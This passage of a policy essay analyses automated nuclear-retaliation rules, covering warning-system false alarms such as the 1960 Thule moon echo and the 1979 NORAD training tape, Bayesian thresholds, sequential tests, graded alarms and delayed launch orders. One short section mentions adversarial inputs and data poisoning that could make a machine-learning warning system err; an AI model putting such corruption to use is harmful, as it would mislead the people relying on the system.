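The calm prior in this example is higher than it looks. If a period lasts ten minutes, a year has 52,560 of them, so a one-in-a-million chance per period adds up to about a 5 percent chance of attack a year. If a surprise attack in peacetime is much less likely than that, a lone alarm deserves even less trust than the table implies. The same sensor would raise about five false alarms a year.

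A designer could make the prior a separate parameter and let someone change it as tension rises. The switch that turned Perimeter on in a crisis did this crudely, with two settings. Podvig reports that the Soviet Union is also believed to have treated an attack as possible only in a crisis, which would give it time to disperse mobile missiles and move its leaders to protected posts. There was therefore a strong bias against acting on a warning in peacetime.

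Barrett and colleagues build a comparable shift into their model, assuming that the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar evidence in calm periods but accept either one in a crisis. The direction of the shift agrees with the formula, since a higher prior lowers the evidence needed. The right size depends on how much the prior has really risen and how many more false signals the crisis produces.

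The prior cannot be measured directly, and it can change while the alarm is in progress. Podvig makes this point in response to the argument that leaders would dismiss a peacetime warning as absurd. He writes that an accident could be severe enough to change their view of the whole situation, and that even good relations suffer sudden setbacks. In the table, raising the prior from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 increases the probability that the same alarm signals a real attack from about 50 percent to 91 percent. Few analysts could defend the choice between those two priors with data.

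### How large is the risk from false alarms?

In the best-known public attempt to quantify the risk, Barrett and colleagues estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch because it mistakenly believed the other had attacked. Their model follows a false alarm through three American conferences. A warning from one sensor leads to a missile display conference, confirmation by a second sensor leads to a threat assessment conference, and high confidence leads to a missile attack conference, in which the president must decide.

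The model bases its frequency of alarms on American records from 1977 to 1983. False signals caused between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and nearly 1,000 altogether. The model uses a figure of zero threat assessment conferences for four of the seven years and two for each of the others. The researchers treat Russian procedures as roughly equivalent. They also assume that false alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that a crisis lasting 13 to 30 days most probably occurs once in 50 years.

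The probability that leaders would launch is much harder to estimate, because they never have. For events that have not occurred in *n* opportunities, the model initially treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the *n* harmless cases. This gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). The estimated chance that the next alarm leads to a launch is therefore one in two with no previous alarms, and still one in ten after eight harmless ones.

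The researchers ran the model with two assumptions about calm periods.

| Estimated annual probability of a launch on a false alarm | Leaders might launch in calm periods too | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

A range that spans a factor of 350 in one column and 5,000 in the other is not much use for setting a threshold. The historical record narrows it only a little. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without such a launch would be about 47 percent, so the record does not rule out that risk.

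The researchers also point out that assuming fewer false alarms raises the model's estimate of the chance that each one escalates, because the estimate then rests on fewer harmless cases. Part of the estimated risk therefore reflects ignorance about leaders rather than evidence that they are reckless. The researchers think they have probably overestimated some individual probabilities, but may have underestimated the total because they left out many ways for the system to fail. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value.

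The trends are more useful. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median annual risk in the first column would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Most of the benefit comes from having more minutes to explain an alarm. If both countries lowered their alert levels half the time, the risk would fall by about half.

Barrett's later paper for RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, also covers conflicts that begin when one country mistakes an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for a provocation, rather than for an attack. The 2013 percentages leave out those conflicts, so they don't measure the total risk of war by mistake.

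### The moon rises over Thule

The BMEWS radar at Thule reached its first operational status on 1 October 1960. On 5 October, by Ray's account, it registered the rising moon as a missile attack, which set off alarm level five, the highest level at the time, at NORAD's operations centre.

The radar projected two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and its computer estimated a missile's path from the points where the missile crossed them. The moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The moon was roughly 80 times as far away as the radar's estimated range. A real missile attack should have produced predicted impact points, but the computer gave none, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues give a similar account but place the echoes in only one fan. They add that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also judged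 the alarm false.

A more dramatic version has since become popular. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Ray gives the alarm level but no such percentage. If the display did show 99.9 percent, it would be easy to mistake that figure for the probability of an attack, when it may well have been the probability that the echoes came from a large object in the beam.

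Under the 1957 requirement for the system, the designers had to make it reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon. The first plans also gave Thule three tracking radars, which would have reduced the rate of false alarms by following individual objects, but budget cuts removed all three from the first phase. The Air Force approved one tracker in August 1960, and workers began building it in the same month as the moon alarm.

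Engineers soon kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, but then vehicles driving near the antennas produced false signals, as did test equipment that technicians used to maintain the receivers. Satellites and their fragments later triggered alarms in both fans at Thule and at the Alaskan site, until another modification in July 1961. Each fix worked, but engineers learned what to fix only after an error had occurred.

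A machine with the rule "launch at level five" would have started a nuclear war in October 1960 in response to radar echoes from the moon. A rule that also required a predicted impact point would have prevented the launch. That requirement would have been easy to write, and its usefulness is obvious now, but it would have been harder to know in September that this was the condition that would matter a month later.

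### VRYAN and the choice of what to measure

The Soviet VRYAN programme went wrong because of something its makers had put in, rather than something they had left out, as at Thule. VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack", was a KGB effort in the early 1980s to detect American preparations for a first strike. It included a computer model that compared the overall strength of the two countries.

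*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model. Its builders set American strength at 100 and considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the model rated the Soviet Union at 45. The figure of 60 was based on a theory that Washington would strike once it was far enough ahead, not on any history of nuclear attacks. The model would therefore treat Soviet economic weakness as a military danger, whatever Washington intended.

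The KGB also sent its stations abroad lists of warning signs to look for, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that colleagues who didn't believe an attack was coming reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them. These reports should have hardly changed the estimated odds of an attack, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1 if officers would send them whether or not an attack was coming. A program that adds up alarming reports without estimating how often they arrive in peacetime will overestimate the chance of an attack.

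VRYAN advised people and could not launch anything, but it shows that a numerical threshold can look objective even when the same worried institution chose both the scale and the cut-off.

### Learning the rule when there are no real attacks

Instead of writing out the conditions, engineers could train a machine-learning system on past sensor data to find patterns that distinguish an attack. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights. Lin explains that these weights contain everything the system has learned, but that a person who inspects them generally cannot turn them into understandable rules. An official can ask why a written rule counts ten missiles as an attack but not nine, whereas a learned system may have no such threshold to question.

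The lack of real attacks is the more basic problem. Engineers would have to train the system on simulations, exercises and test launches, which reflect what its designers expect an attack to look like. Lin notes that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with the truth. Testers could do this more easily for false alarms than for missed attacks. With the numbers from the earlier example, they would need about 30,000 quiet periods without an error to be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent per period. At ten minutes each, this would take seven months. To be equally confident that the system detects at least 99 percent of attacks, they would need about 300 real attacks without a miss, and they have none. Simulated attacks help only if they resemble real ones. The seven months of testing would also measure the false-alarm rate only in peacetime,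 although the rate in a crisis matters most.

Training data also contain a hidden prior, which is the share of cases that are attacks. Suppose designers make half of the training cases attacks, because a system trained only on quiet days would learn to answer "no" every time. If the trained system then gives a 99 percent chance of attack, the evidence behind that figure has a likelihood ratio of only 99. If the true prior is one in a million, the real chance is about one in 10,000. Statisticians know how to correct for this, but the correction requires the true prior, which someone has to supply from outside the data.

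Lin's example is the false alarm of November 1979, when an operational American warning computer received a training tape of a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, since a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Recognising the error required someone to look beyond the sensor data. The argument is strongest for a system that receives only data passing through the affected computer. A system could detect the conflict if its designers had also given it an independent feed straight from the radars.

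More accurate sensors and software would make the errors rarer. But Podvig warns that a sudden upgrade could increase people's trust more than it improves performance, because operators would have no time to adjust their confidence through experience. For the same reason, whoever sets the threshold for a new learned system would have little evidence except its results in simulation.

### An adversary who knows the threshold

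The errors so far have come from nature, machinery and the designers' own assumptions, but an adversary would look for errors deliberately. If a rule counts ten or more missiles as an attack, an enemy who knows this can fire nine at the leaders and their command posts without triggering retaliation. Lowering the threshold to one closes that gap, but then a single accidental launch or research rocket is enough to meet it.

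The history of BMEWS includes several ways to evade a fixed detector. Wainstein and colleagues list low-angle missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and weapons that travel partly in orbit, which the Soviet Union began testing in the late 1960s. Ray describes how engineers modified one Alaskan radar beam to detect missiles flying below its normal coverage. The Air Defense Command also asked for a radar to fill a low-altitude gap between Greenland and England, but the Defense Department refused. Any state that knew of the gap would have known that an attack through it would produce the answer "no attack" regardless of the threshold.

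The motive for pushing a system over its threshold is less obvious. A state that faked an attack on itself would invite real retaliation. A third party might have a motive, and Barrett and colleagues include the case of terrorists who explode a nuclear device that one country mistakes for the other's attack. In their main case, they estimate that this causes the most serious kind of false warning about 0.0006 times a year at the median, compared with 0.01 for ordinary false alarms. Those figures are for warnings that people then evaluate. If a machine launched whenever known conditions were met, a third party would only have to create those conditions and would not have to persuade a president, which is harder.

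Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could deceive, black out or attack the radars, but that staff could treat the interference itself as a sign of attack. An adversary can exploit jamming whichever way the rule treats it. If the rule ignores interference, an attacker can use it to conceal a strike, but if the rule counts it, interference alone moves the system closer to launch.

Machine learning gives an adversary further options. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes false inputs that cause a neural network to make a confident mistake, and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the training data so that the system learns the wrong lesson. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, are more worried about less protected systems around the core, such as the satellites that relay images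 and the simulators that planners use to test strategies. That worry seems well placed, because a system with no real attacks to learn from would depend heavily on simulators. An enemy who altered the simulations could shift the threshold without touching the warning system.

States can respond by keeping their parameters secret or changing them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that planners may already create uncertainty about when they would launch, to complicate an enemy's plans. Podvig makes a similar argument for taking missiles off alert secretly, because an attacker who can never tell which day the missiles are off alert must assume they are always ready. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the values, and a foreign government cannot adjust its behaviour to avoid a limit it does not know.

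### The case for deciding in advance

Setting parameters in advance has advantages over leaving a leader to form a judgement during six minutes of alarm. Planners can argue about the parameters for months, call in critics and run thousands of simulated alarms. The threshold does not fall because it is three in the morning or because someone in the room has raised their voice. After an error, investigators can find the value that caused it and change it everywhere at once. The moon never triggered a false alarm in BMEWS again after the engineers' fix, whereas a lesson learned only by the duty crew could have been lost when the crew left.

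Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has also improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants, and that nuclear operations have used systems of explicit if-then rules for decades. They add that such systems work well in predictable settings but often poorly in new ones. Autopilot designers can learn from millions of flights, while designers of a retaliation system would have no real cases to learn from before its first use.

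Written rules have an advantage over learned ones here because a developer can inspect each condition and an institution can control who changes it. Hayes describes an office within US Strategic Command that oversees missile warning standards and uses review boards to control changes to equipment and procedures. The public can take little part in this oversight. The command issued its instruction in 2011, and Hayes's institute received a redacted copy in 2018 after a freedom of information request.

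The argument for deciding early is strongest for the costs, C_FA and C_M. A president with six minutes to decide knows no more about how bad a mistaken nuclear war would be than advisers do in an ordinary year, and is in a much worse position to think about it. A state could therefore sensibly fix the costs in advance. But someone would still have to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, because that probability depends on what has happened that week, and perhaps that hour.

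## What is lost when the machine cannot answer "maybe"

If officials have agreed on how bad each kind of error would be and the machine has a sound estimate of the prior, it can calculate how likely an attack is, but a yes-or-no answer conveys very little of that calculation. With the threshold at 50 percent, estimates of 51 percent and 99 percent both become "launch", even though 49 out of 100 alarms would be false at 51 percent and only one at 99 percent. An estimate of 49 percent becomes "do not launch", although it is almost the same as 51 percent.

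The evidence has to be reduced to a yes or no at some point, but doing so early does more damage because it leaves every later stage with less information. Suppose one sensor gives a reading that is twice as likely during an attack as without one, and another gives a reading that is 100 times as likely when there is no attack. If their errors are independent, the two readings together are 50 times as likely without an attack as with one. But if each sensor reports only yes or no, the next stage receives one "yes" and one "no", with nothing to show that the evidence for "no" was much stronger.

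Software can reduce an uncertain estimate to yes or no before any person sees the data. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) points out that an operator reading radar data judges whether a missile is there, whereas an algorithm may output only whether an attack is in progress. The paper imagines a sergeant in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw output. New software has made the raw data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to report. The story is fiction, but it would be easy to build a display that shows only the word "attack" when the estimated probability is 51 percent.

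### Rules with a third answer

Statisticians have long known how to include a "maybe." Abraham Wald published the best-known version in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), after wartime work on problems such as how many items an inspector must test before accepting a batch. Wald's rule has two limits instead of one threshold. After each observation, the tester updates the likelihood ratio of the evidence so far. The answer is yes if the ratio reaches the upper limit and no if it falls to the lower one. If the ratio is between the limits, the tester makes another observation.

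The limits follow from the error rates that the designer will accept. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a missed attack, then approximately:

upper limit = (1 − β) / α
lower limit = β / (1 − α)

With α at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5 percent, the upper limit is 950 and the lower limit is about 1/20. Suppose each radar sweep that shows a missile multiplies the ratio by 5, and each sweep that shows nothing divides it by 5. Starting from 1, the ratio reaches 625 after four positive sweeps, still a "maybe", and 3,125 after the fifth, a yes. Two empty sweeps at the start would instead bring it to 1/25, a no. A yes takes more evidence than a no because this designer tolerates fewer false alarms than missed attacks.

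Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations of this kind, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, which makes the method attractive when time is short. But with a prior of one in a million, even a ratio of 3,125 gives only about a 0.3 percent probability of attack, so a rule for calm days would need a much higher upper limit and therefore more sweeps.

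Wald's basic test also has no time limit, so it may not finish before a missile arrives. If the radar sweeps once a minute and only four minutes remain, the test in the example cannot reach a yes in time. The designer must then decide how to treat an unfinished test. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, cites a definition of launch on warning under which the state treats any situation it cannot call a non-threat as a threat, and launches. That turns every remaining "maybe" into a yes. Marsh objected that American warning officers did not work this way, since people had to judge the evidence at each stage.

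C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, analysed a different third answer. A machine that is unsure of a letter can reject it and pass it to a person. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that if a rejection is a fraction *d* as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *d*. For example, if passing a letter to a person is a tenth as bad as misreading it, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90 percent confident.

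With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50 percent. If declining to answer is at least half as bad as an error, the machine should therefore always answer, even if its software allows it to decline. Passing a case to a person also helps only if that person knows something the machine does not, or has time to find it out.

### The price of waiting

The threshold formula can also include a third answer, waiting. Suppose launching on a false alarm does 100 units of harm (C_FA) and failing to answer a real attack does 50 (C_M). With only two answers, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 50), or 67 percent. Now suppose the president can wait, and waiting will reveal whether the attack is real. If there is no attack, waiting does no harm. If there is one, waiting does *w* units of harm, because some missiles, commanders or communication lines may be gone by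 the time the president knows.

Launching at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 100, where *p* is the probability of an attack. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *w*. Launching at once is therefore better only when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + *w*)

| Cost of waiting if the attack is real (*w*) | Launch at once only above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 50 | 67% |

At a probability of 75 percent, a rule with two answers would launch, with an expected loss of 25. If *w* is 5, the expected loss from waiting is only 3.75, so the missing "maybe" makes the expected loss almost seven times as large. If *w* is 25, waiting has an expected loss of 18.75, which is still better than launching, though not by much. If *w* is 50, waiting is as bad as not retaliating at all, so the threshold returns to 67 percent and the choice is binary again.

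In this simple version, a firm "no" is never better than waiting. In practice, waiting on alert does some harm even when no attack is coming, since it can frighten the other side or cause accidents. If that harm is half a unit and *w* is 25, the best rule is to stand down when the probability of an attack is below about 2 percent, wait when it is between 2 and 80 percent, and launch when it is higher. The range in which waiting is best shrinks as *w* rises and disappears just before *w* reaches 50.

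Flight time largely determines whether a middle band exists. In Marsh's model, a second type of sensor confirms a launch 3 to 7 minutes after the system first labels it a threat. For an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight, the president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide after that confirmation, depending on how fast the second detection comes and how long the launch procedure takes. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, the president would have at most three minutes, and none if sending and carrying out the order took six minutes rather than three, which Marsh thought more realistic.

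Marsh also estimated how much safer it is to wait for a second sensor. NORAD's records contained six false alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, or about one a year by her count. If a president launched on any such alarm from one type of sensor, the average time until a mistaken nuclear war could be as short as a year. If launch required two independent false alarms within 27 minutes of each other, the chance per alarm would be 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, and the average time until a mistaken war would be about 19,500 years.

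The second figure is far too reassuring because it assumes that the false alarms are independent. If one alarm in 100 came from a fault that made both types of sensor appear to agree, the average wait would fall to about a century. Such faults were a real possibility. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, lists four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. One was the training-tape alarm of November 1979, and another followed a chip failure in NORAD's communications equipment. Both faults occurred downstream of the sensors, where data from several of them were combined. Even with such faults, waiting a few minutes would raise the average from a year to about a century.

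A "maybe" therefore depends on time and surviving forces as well as on software. The same program could have a useful third answer when missiles are fired from Siberia but not when they are fired from a submarine near the coast. A state that protected its submarines and command posts well enough to lower *w* would regain the third answer without changing the software.

### Grades in real warning systems

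Existing warning systems already produce graded answers, though the grades don't all measure the same thing. American officers attach a level of confidence to each assessment. According to Marsh's 1985 account, they chose between low and high, and NORAD's commander reported high confidence when more than one type of sensor had confirmed the threat. "High" therefore described where the evidence came from and did not correspond to any particular probability. Today's scale has several levels, but staff still reduce it to a yes or a no when they use it to decide whether to call the president.

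The conferences are a more useful kind of grading because each type allows different actions. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 about possible threats. Only two events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and can order steps to protect the forces, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. None led to a missile attack conference with the president. An aircraft that takes off on a false alarm can land, so officers can act on weak evidence without treating it as proof. The Soviet preliminary command had a similar purpose, although it left the forces closer to launch.

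The Soviet system graded alarms by size, and Podvig gives the categories as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Size is some evidence of whether an attack is real, because a country that starts a nuclear war is unlikely to do it with one missile. Marsh makes the same point about American warnings, and adds that a single missile reported with high confidence would put the president in an extremely difficult position. But a large alarm can also be false, as in November 1979, when a training tape showed a mass raid that did not exist. Podvig thinks that Soviet "massive launch" alarms may have gone up the chain automatically, with lower command centres evaluating them afterwards, which would mean that the most serious alarms reached the top with the least human checking.

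A warning system can also rate its own coverage. The 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses rates each type of sensor by how much of a threat area it covers: red below 25 percent, yellow from 25 to 74.9 percent and green from 75 percent. The rating helps a commander interpret a report of "no missiles detected", which is weak evidence when coverage is red. The colours discard some information, because 25 percent and 74.9 percent are both yellow. The same instruction requires staff at theatre warning units who release a false report to cancel it immediately, so the original "yes" is provisional, whereas a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

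Hayes objects to the instruction's demand for "unambiguous" strategic warning. He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that a system designed around unambiguous information is often misleading "if not delusional". Unambiguous warning is a reasonable goal for engineers, but requiring it in every report could encourage staff to sound certain when the evidence is not.

### How people respond to graded alarms

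In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested whether people do better when an alarm includes a likelihood. The volunteers' main task was tracking, but they also had to judge whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, through colours or synthetic speech. These graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention, and people used the likelihoods in their own judgements. The extra information did not necessarily add to their workload.

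Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and yes-or-no alarms directly in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Their volunteers also had two tasks, and some could check an alarm against the raw data. People trusted the graded system more, followed its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. Access to the raw data improved decisions about alarms with either system, but checking it worsened performance on the other task only with the yes-or-no system.

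Graded alarms help an operator choose which alarms to check. Suppose 10 out of 100 alarms are real and the operator has time to check 20. If all the alarms look alike, the operator will find two real ones on average. Now suppose the system marks 20 alarms as "probable", of which eight are real, and 80 as "possible", of which two are real. An operator who checks only the "probable" alarms will find eight real ones but always miss the other two, and may learn to treat "possible" as "no".

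These experiments are only loosely comparable to a nuclear alarm. Volunteers in a laboratory hear many alarms, so they can learn how reliable each grade is. A missile warning officer sees plenty of harmless launches and faults but no real attacks, so nobody can learn from experience how often a "high confidence" warning of a real attack is correct. The results support showing people the machine's uncertainty, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a president who hears "70 percent" with six minutes left would decide better than one who hears "attack".

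### Building delay into the decision

Several American specialists would rather extend the time a president can wait before responding. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, proposes that planners assume a response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours. Launch under attack would then be an option only during an extreme alert, and even then it would not be the default. Paul Davis is a former senior Pentagon official who supports nuclear modernisation and opposes further cuts to the strategic arsenal, so support for delay is not limited to advocates of disarmament.

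Advocates of "de-alerting" want to build in a physical delay, for example by altering missiles so that preparing them for launch takes hours, days or months. This removes the immediate "yes". Ford argues that leaders' decision time is more important than alert status, which matters mainly when warning is short and leaders have a reason to hurry. He would keep the missiles ready but give leaders less reason to hurry, through missile defences and above all through command links that can survive an attack. In the earlier example, de-alerting forces a leader to wait whatever *w* is, while Ford's approach lowers *w* and leaves the choice open.

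Congress asked for a study of these options in 2018. The House wanted it to examine reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate changed the subject to ways of giving the president more time to decide. The resulting Institute for Defense Analyses study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), recommends earlier warning, better-prepared advisers and more survivable forces and communications. Chambers and colleagues agree that survivable forces make a decision less urgent. But they reject giving up prompt launch, because doing so would deny the president an option in extreme circumstances and show adversaries that the option was gone.

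Their worry is part of a broader objection that a known delay invites a decapitation strike during the wait. Surviving submarines don't fully answer this objection, because they need an order to launch. Davis recalls that, in the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s, American retaliation would have been devastating even after a Soviet first strike, though it might have been less coherent. Military advisers could still have told a president that nobody could be certain the command system would work after an attack. The Soviet plan to wait for explosions before retaliating had the same weakness, which is why it needed reserve command posts.

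Winnefeld tries to avoid the objection with a delayed order, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would give the order before the wait begins, and submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out unless the president cancelled it. A president who survived a real attack could also change the response after learning more. Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about the option because otherwise it could not deter them from a decapitation strike.

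Falcone and colleagues support the idea and add that the president could give the delayed order to only some of the forces, for instance by keeping bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. They also cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike, which would make *w* smaller than Cold War planners feared.

Winnefeld stresses that the president remains in control, unlike under the Soviet "Dead Hand" as he understands it. That is true when the president gives the order, but afterwards silence counts as a yes, as in the early plan for Perimeter that Soviet officials rejected. A delayed order is safe only if a cancellation reaches every unit that holds it.

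Extending the example shows how much depends on this. Suppose ordinary waiting costs 25 in a real attack, and a delayed order reduces this to 10 because the response no longer depends on the president's survival. Let *r* be the chance that a cancellation fails after a false alarm. The delayed order is better than ordinary waiting when

*p* × (25 − 10) > (1 − *p*) × 100 × *r*

If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the delayed order is worth giving whenever the probability of attack exceeds about 0.7 percent. Having the option of a delayed order also raises the threshold for launching at once from 80 to 91 percent, which is the benefit Winnefeld wants. If *r* is 1 in 20, the delayed order is worth giving only when the probability of attack exceeds 25 percent.

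Winnefeld considers a failed cancellation extremely unlikely, because it would take a false warning, a launch order and either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the sudden incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. But a very small *r* would justify giving the order on alarms that are more than 99 percent likely to be false. Presidents might then give it often, and the cancellation would have to work each time. The events may also be linked, since an adversary could, as Falcone and colleagues acknowledge, fake an attack across several systems, provoke a delayed order and then disrupt communications. They reply that, with no real attack under way, other means of communication would remain, with hours to use them. That answer is good for a country at peace but weaker in a conventional war, when an enemy may already be attacking satellites and relay stations.

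### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has a much older way of giving an order before the evidence exists. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines. A commander would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

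The historian Peter Hennessy and others have described the choices that officials put to a prime minister. The letter can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to place the submarine under the command of an ally (usually named as the United States or Australia), or to use his or her own judgement. Outsiders do not know which of these any serving prime minister has chosen.

"Use your own judgement" is a "maybe" in Chow's sense, because the prime minister passes the case to someone who will know more. The prime minister writes in peacetime, without knowing who will attack, how much of Britain will survive or whether the war will already be over. The commander may know some of this. A hidden submarine can also wait for days or weeks, so the commander loses little by taking time to find out more. A bunker crew with minutes to act and only a few instruments would gain much less from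 the same instruction.

The instruction does not remove the binary choice, since the submarine commander must eventually fire or not fire. The commander must also first decide whether the government is really gone, which is another yes-or-no question. This reportedly requires a series of checks, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Silence is indirect evidence, as is Perimeter's broken line to the General Staff, but the commander, unlike Perimeter, can keep listening.

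### Training a machine to abstain

A machine could have a "maybe" output and still hardly ever use it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why. Most tests of AI language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores therefore reward guessing.

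OpenAI published an example with the paper, using two of its 2025 models on a test of factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers, but also almost three times as many wrong ones. The difference may not matter much for a trivia question, but someone choosing software for a warning centre by accuracy alone would pick the wrong model.

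More reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including many with no proper answer because the facts were unknown, essential information was missing or the premise was false. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24 percent worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. Carefully written instructions helped, but the researchers concluded that the underlying weakness remained. These tests of text models do not show how a system trained on radar and satellite data would behave. However, such a system would also be rewarded for guessing if its developers labelled every simulated case "attack" or "no attack" and scored only the share it got right.

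Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. For a model that should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 80 percent, the penalty is four points, so a model that is 70 percent sure would expect to lose half a point by answering and does better to abstain.

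The same scoring could apply to a "launch now" output. With the threshold from the waiting example, *t* / (1 − *t*) equals C_FA / *w*, so the penalty for a false "launch now" should be 20 points when *w* is 5, four when *w* is 25 and two when *w* is 50. No single penalty is right for every attack, because *w* is higher for a submarine missile ten minutes away than for an intercontinental missile half an hour away. A system trained with the wrong penalty would wait too long, or launch when it still had time to find out more.

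## What people did when the warning system said yes

A rule for automatic retaliation would replace the people who now judge whether a warning is real. Most of the public evidence on how well people make this judgment comes from four false alarms: two in the United States (November 1979 and June 1980), one in the Soviet Union (September 1983) and one in Russia (January 1995). Declassified memos describe the American cases almost minute by minute. Podvig found practically no documents on the Soviet and Russian cases, so accounts of them rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

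### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. According to its *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a set of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The more common account is that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

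In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded an account that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for President Carter. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. But the warning satellites and some of the radars also sent their data straight to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, where officers saw within 60 seconds that it did not match NORAD's. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had not detected any launches.

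The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the officers on it rejected the alarm less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's formal assessment. Under White House instructions for such calls, which the National Security Archive has published, a threat assessment conference would immediately become a missile attack conference if NORAD rated its confidence as medium or high.

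At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised their alert level. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. These accounts could both be true, since a warning is not an order to raise the alert level. But Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which contradicts Brown. Brown had better access to the facts, though he had an interest in reassuring the president.

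The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". One side's precautions can look to the other like evidence of an attack. Journalists later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

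### The faulty chip

The first alarm of 1980 came on 28 May. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that Strategic Air Command's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while a backup command post showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

In the early hours of 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, but six minutes after the first false reading it showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

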